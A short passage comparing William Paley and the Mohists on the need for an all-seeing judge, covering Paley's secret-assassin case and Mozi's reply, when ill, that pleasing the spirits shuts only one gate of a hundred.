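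Paley and the Mohists both needed a judge who sees everything. Paley considers an assassin who secretly kills a rich tyrant whose heir is generous. He answers that a rule permitting such killings would be disastrous, and that God will bring secret acts to light at the Last Judgement. The Mohists' Heaven sees into empty woods and valleys, but they expected its rewards and punishments in this life, where people can check whether they come. In Book 48 Mozi falls ill, and a follower asks how this can happen to a sage if the spirits reward the good. Mozi replies that illness has many causes, such as cold, heat and overwork, and that pleasing the spirits is like shutting one gate out of a hundred, when a thief can still come in by the others.
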